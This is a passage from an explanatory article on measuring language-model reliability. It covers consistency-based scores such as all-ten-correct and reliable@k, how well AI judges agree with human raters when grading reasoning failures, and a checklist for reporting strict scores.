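Some benchmarks make consistency part of the definition of a correct answer. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Heuristic Override Benchmark, a set of 500 questions where an obvious cue points to the wrong answer. It generalises a question that spread widely online about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Walking seems sensible for such a short distance, but the car has to be there. The team asked each question ten times and counted it as solved only if all ten answers were right.

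Under the ten-out-of-ten rule, fourteen models scored between 49.6% and 74.6%, while their average accuracy per attempt was between 70.3% and 86.0%. The rule also changes the order of some models. DeepSeek R1 got 83.1% of single attempts right and Claude Opus 4.6 got 79.5%, but under the rule Claude Opus 4.6 solved 68.0% of questions and DeepSeek R1 solved 64.2%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did best, made all its mistakes on about a quarter of the benchmark. It answered 373 questions correctly in all ten attempts. On the other 127, it was correct in 568 of 1,270 attempts, or about 45%. If it had had the same 86% chance of being correct on every question, it would have got all ten attempts right on only about 22% of questions. The difference between the two scores therefore doesn't mean that the models are erratic on every question.

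Part of the gap is hard to explain. Li and colleagues ran four of the models with greedy decoding (temperature zero), so the two scores should be nearly equal. But one of those models, GPT-OSS-20B, got 79.1% of attempts right and only 51.0% of questions right on all ten attempts. Either the ten attempts differed in some other way, or the setting didn't work as intended.

Ten correct answers don't prove that the model reasoned correctly either. The benchmark contains matched questions with the hidden obstacle removed, such as going to the car wash only to pick up a gift card. Twelve of the fourteen models did worse on these. Some models may therefore tend to recommend the option that takes more effort, which is right when there is an obstacle but often wrong when there isn't. Requiring correct answers to both questions of a pair would test the models' understanding more strictly.

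### Different wordings of the same request

Dong and colleagues measure whether a model can handle similar requests from different people, which repeating one prompt doesn't show. Their metric, reliable@k, gives credit only if the model succeeds on all k versions of a request. They made nine new versions of each of the 541 IFEval prompts by rephrasing it, adding a harmless extra instruction, or changing the task or one of its details.

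GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original prompts, but passed all ten versions for only 78.4% of them. For four models, the team also measured the all-success score over ten repeats of the original prompt:

| Model | Original prompt | Same prompt, all 10 attempts | All 10 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 85.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 71.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2% | 67.0% | 52.5% |
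| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0% | 53.0% | 34.8% |

Changing the request therefore causes more failures than repeating it. But sensitivity to wording doesn't explain all of the extra failures, because some of the new versions are harder. For example, one replaces "at least 400 words" with "around 450 words", a more demanding constraint. Reporting the three kinds of change separately, as the team also did on smaller groups of prompts, makes it easier to see how many failures come from rephrasing alone.

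### Partial credit for reasoning steps

A program can check a passport number, but giving partial credit for reasoning usually requires a judge to interpret the model's working and decide whether a step is correct, or what kind of mistake it contains. The judge is often an AI model, and AI models are much less reliable at this than at marking final answers.

Beesetty's study shows how large the difference can be. It used one AI model, Claude Sonnet 5, to judge whether each final answer from the twelve models was right and to look for signs of several kinds of failure in their solutions. One was "compositional collapse", in which a model notices a necessary part of the problem and then drops or misuses it. Native speakers of the eleven languages judged 179 of the same solutions.

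The inspector and the human raters agreed almost perfectly on whether answers were correct, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.932. On whether a wrong answer showed compositional collapse, kappa was 0.093. The formula shows why this is so low:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The inspector and the raters agreed on 50.7% of the 142 wrong answers, and they would have agreed on 45.7% by chance. Dividing the 5-point difference by the 54.3 points between chance and full agreement gives about 0.09.

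The failure label is still meaningful, because a second group of native speakers judged the same answers and agreed fairly well with the first, with a kappa of 0.659 on the 121 answers where both groups gave a definite verdict. When Beesetty gave the inspector the same instructions as the people, its kappa with the second group rose to 0.636, so the earlier disagreement came largely from the original prompt. That prompt defined the failure more broadly and asked the inspector to look for evidence of every kind of failure in every solution, which may have encouraged it to find some.

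The share of failures assigned to each category also depended on the arbitrary order in which the program tried the labels. Half of the wrong answers had signs of more than one kind of failure, and the program gave each answer the first label that fitted. Changing the order moved the share of compositional collapse from 26.4% to 76.4%. A paper that reported only one of those figures could have presented collapse as either a minor problem or the main one.

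Deciding whether a step is right should be easier than naming the type of failure, so these figures don't apply directly to every score for reasoning steps. But high agreement on final answers is not evidence that a judge can grade steps. Evaluators should have at least two people independently label a sample of steps, then compare the judge's labels with both sets. If the people disagree, the definition needs revising. If only the judge disagrees, the problem is more likely to be the judge or its prompt.

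The sample also has to include difficult cases. When Beesetty had results from only six languages, the inspector and the native speakers seemed to find compositional collapse about equally often, at 62.1% and 58.6%. Those first results came from the languages in which the models did best. With all eleven languages, the inspector's rate was 66.2% and the native speakers' was 36.6%, though much of that difference came from two problems that had faulty translations.

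### A reporting checklist

The table below lists what a reader needs to interpret a strict score. The second column gives this information for the travel agency's eight-field forms.

| What to report | Travel agency example |
|---|---|
| What counts as success in use, and why | Every field must be right, because the airline rejects other forms |
| How the task divides into conditions, and how the average weights them | Eight fields with equal weight, and no averaging over form lengths |
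| Model version, prompt, sampling settings and output limit | The same for all forms, except for 40 answers rerun with a higher limit |
| Tasks removed, and how the evaluator chose them | Ten of 60 emails, which staff couldn't complete either |
| Format errors, refusals and incomplete answers | Strict accuracy is 32% without the corrections for format and length, and 43% with them |
| Both scores for each k | 94% and 94% for one field, 89% and 67% for four, 79% and 43% for eight |
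| The independence prediction, for each model and task before averaging | 43% |
| The prediction from conditions tested alone | 64%, so there is combination failure, all of it on messy emails |
| Number of tasks, attempts per task, and an interval | 50 emails with ten attempts each, 95% interval from 32% to 55% |
| For scores of zero, the upper limit | 11% if 25 independent attempts had all failed |
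| Average, any-success and all-success scores, with K | 43%, 52% and 31% for K = 3 |
| Who or what graded the conditions, and how well graders agree | A program, using values that two members of staff agreed on |
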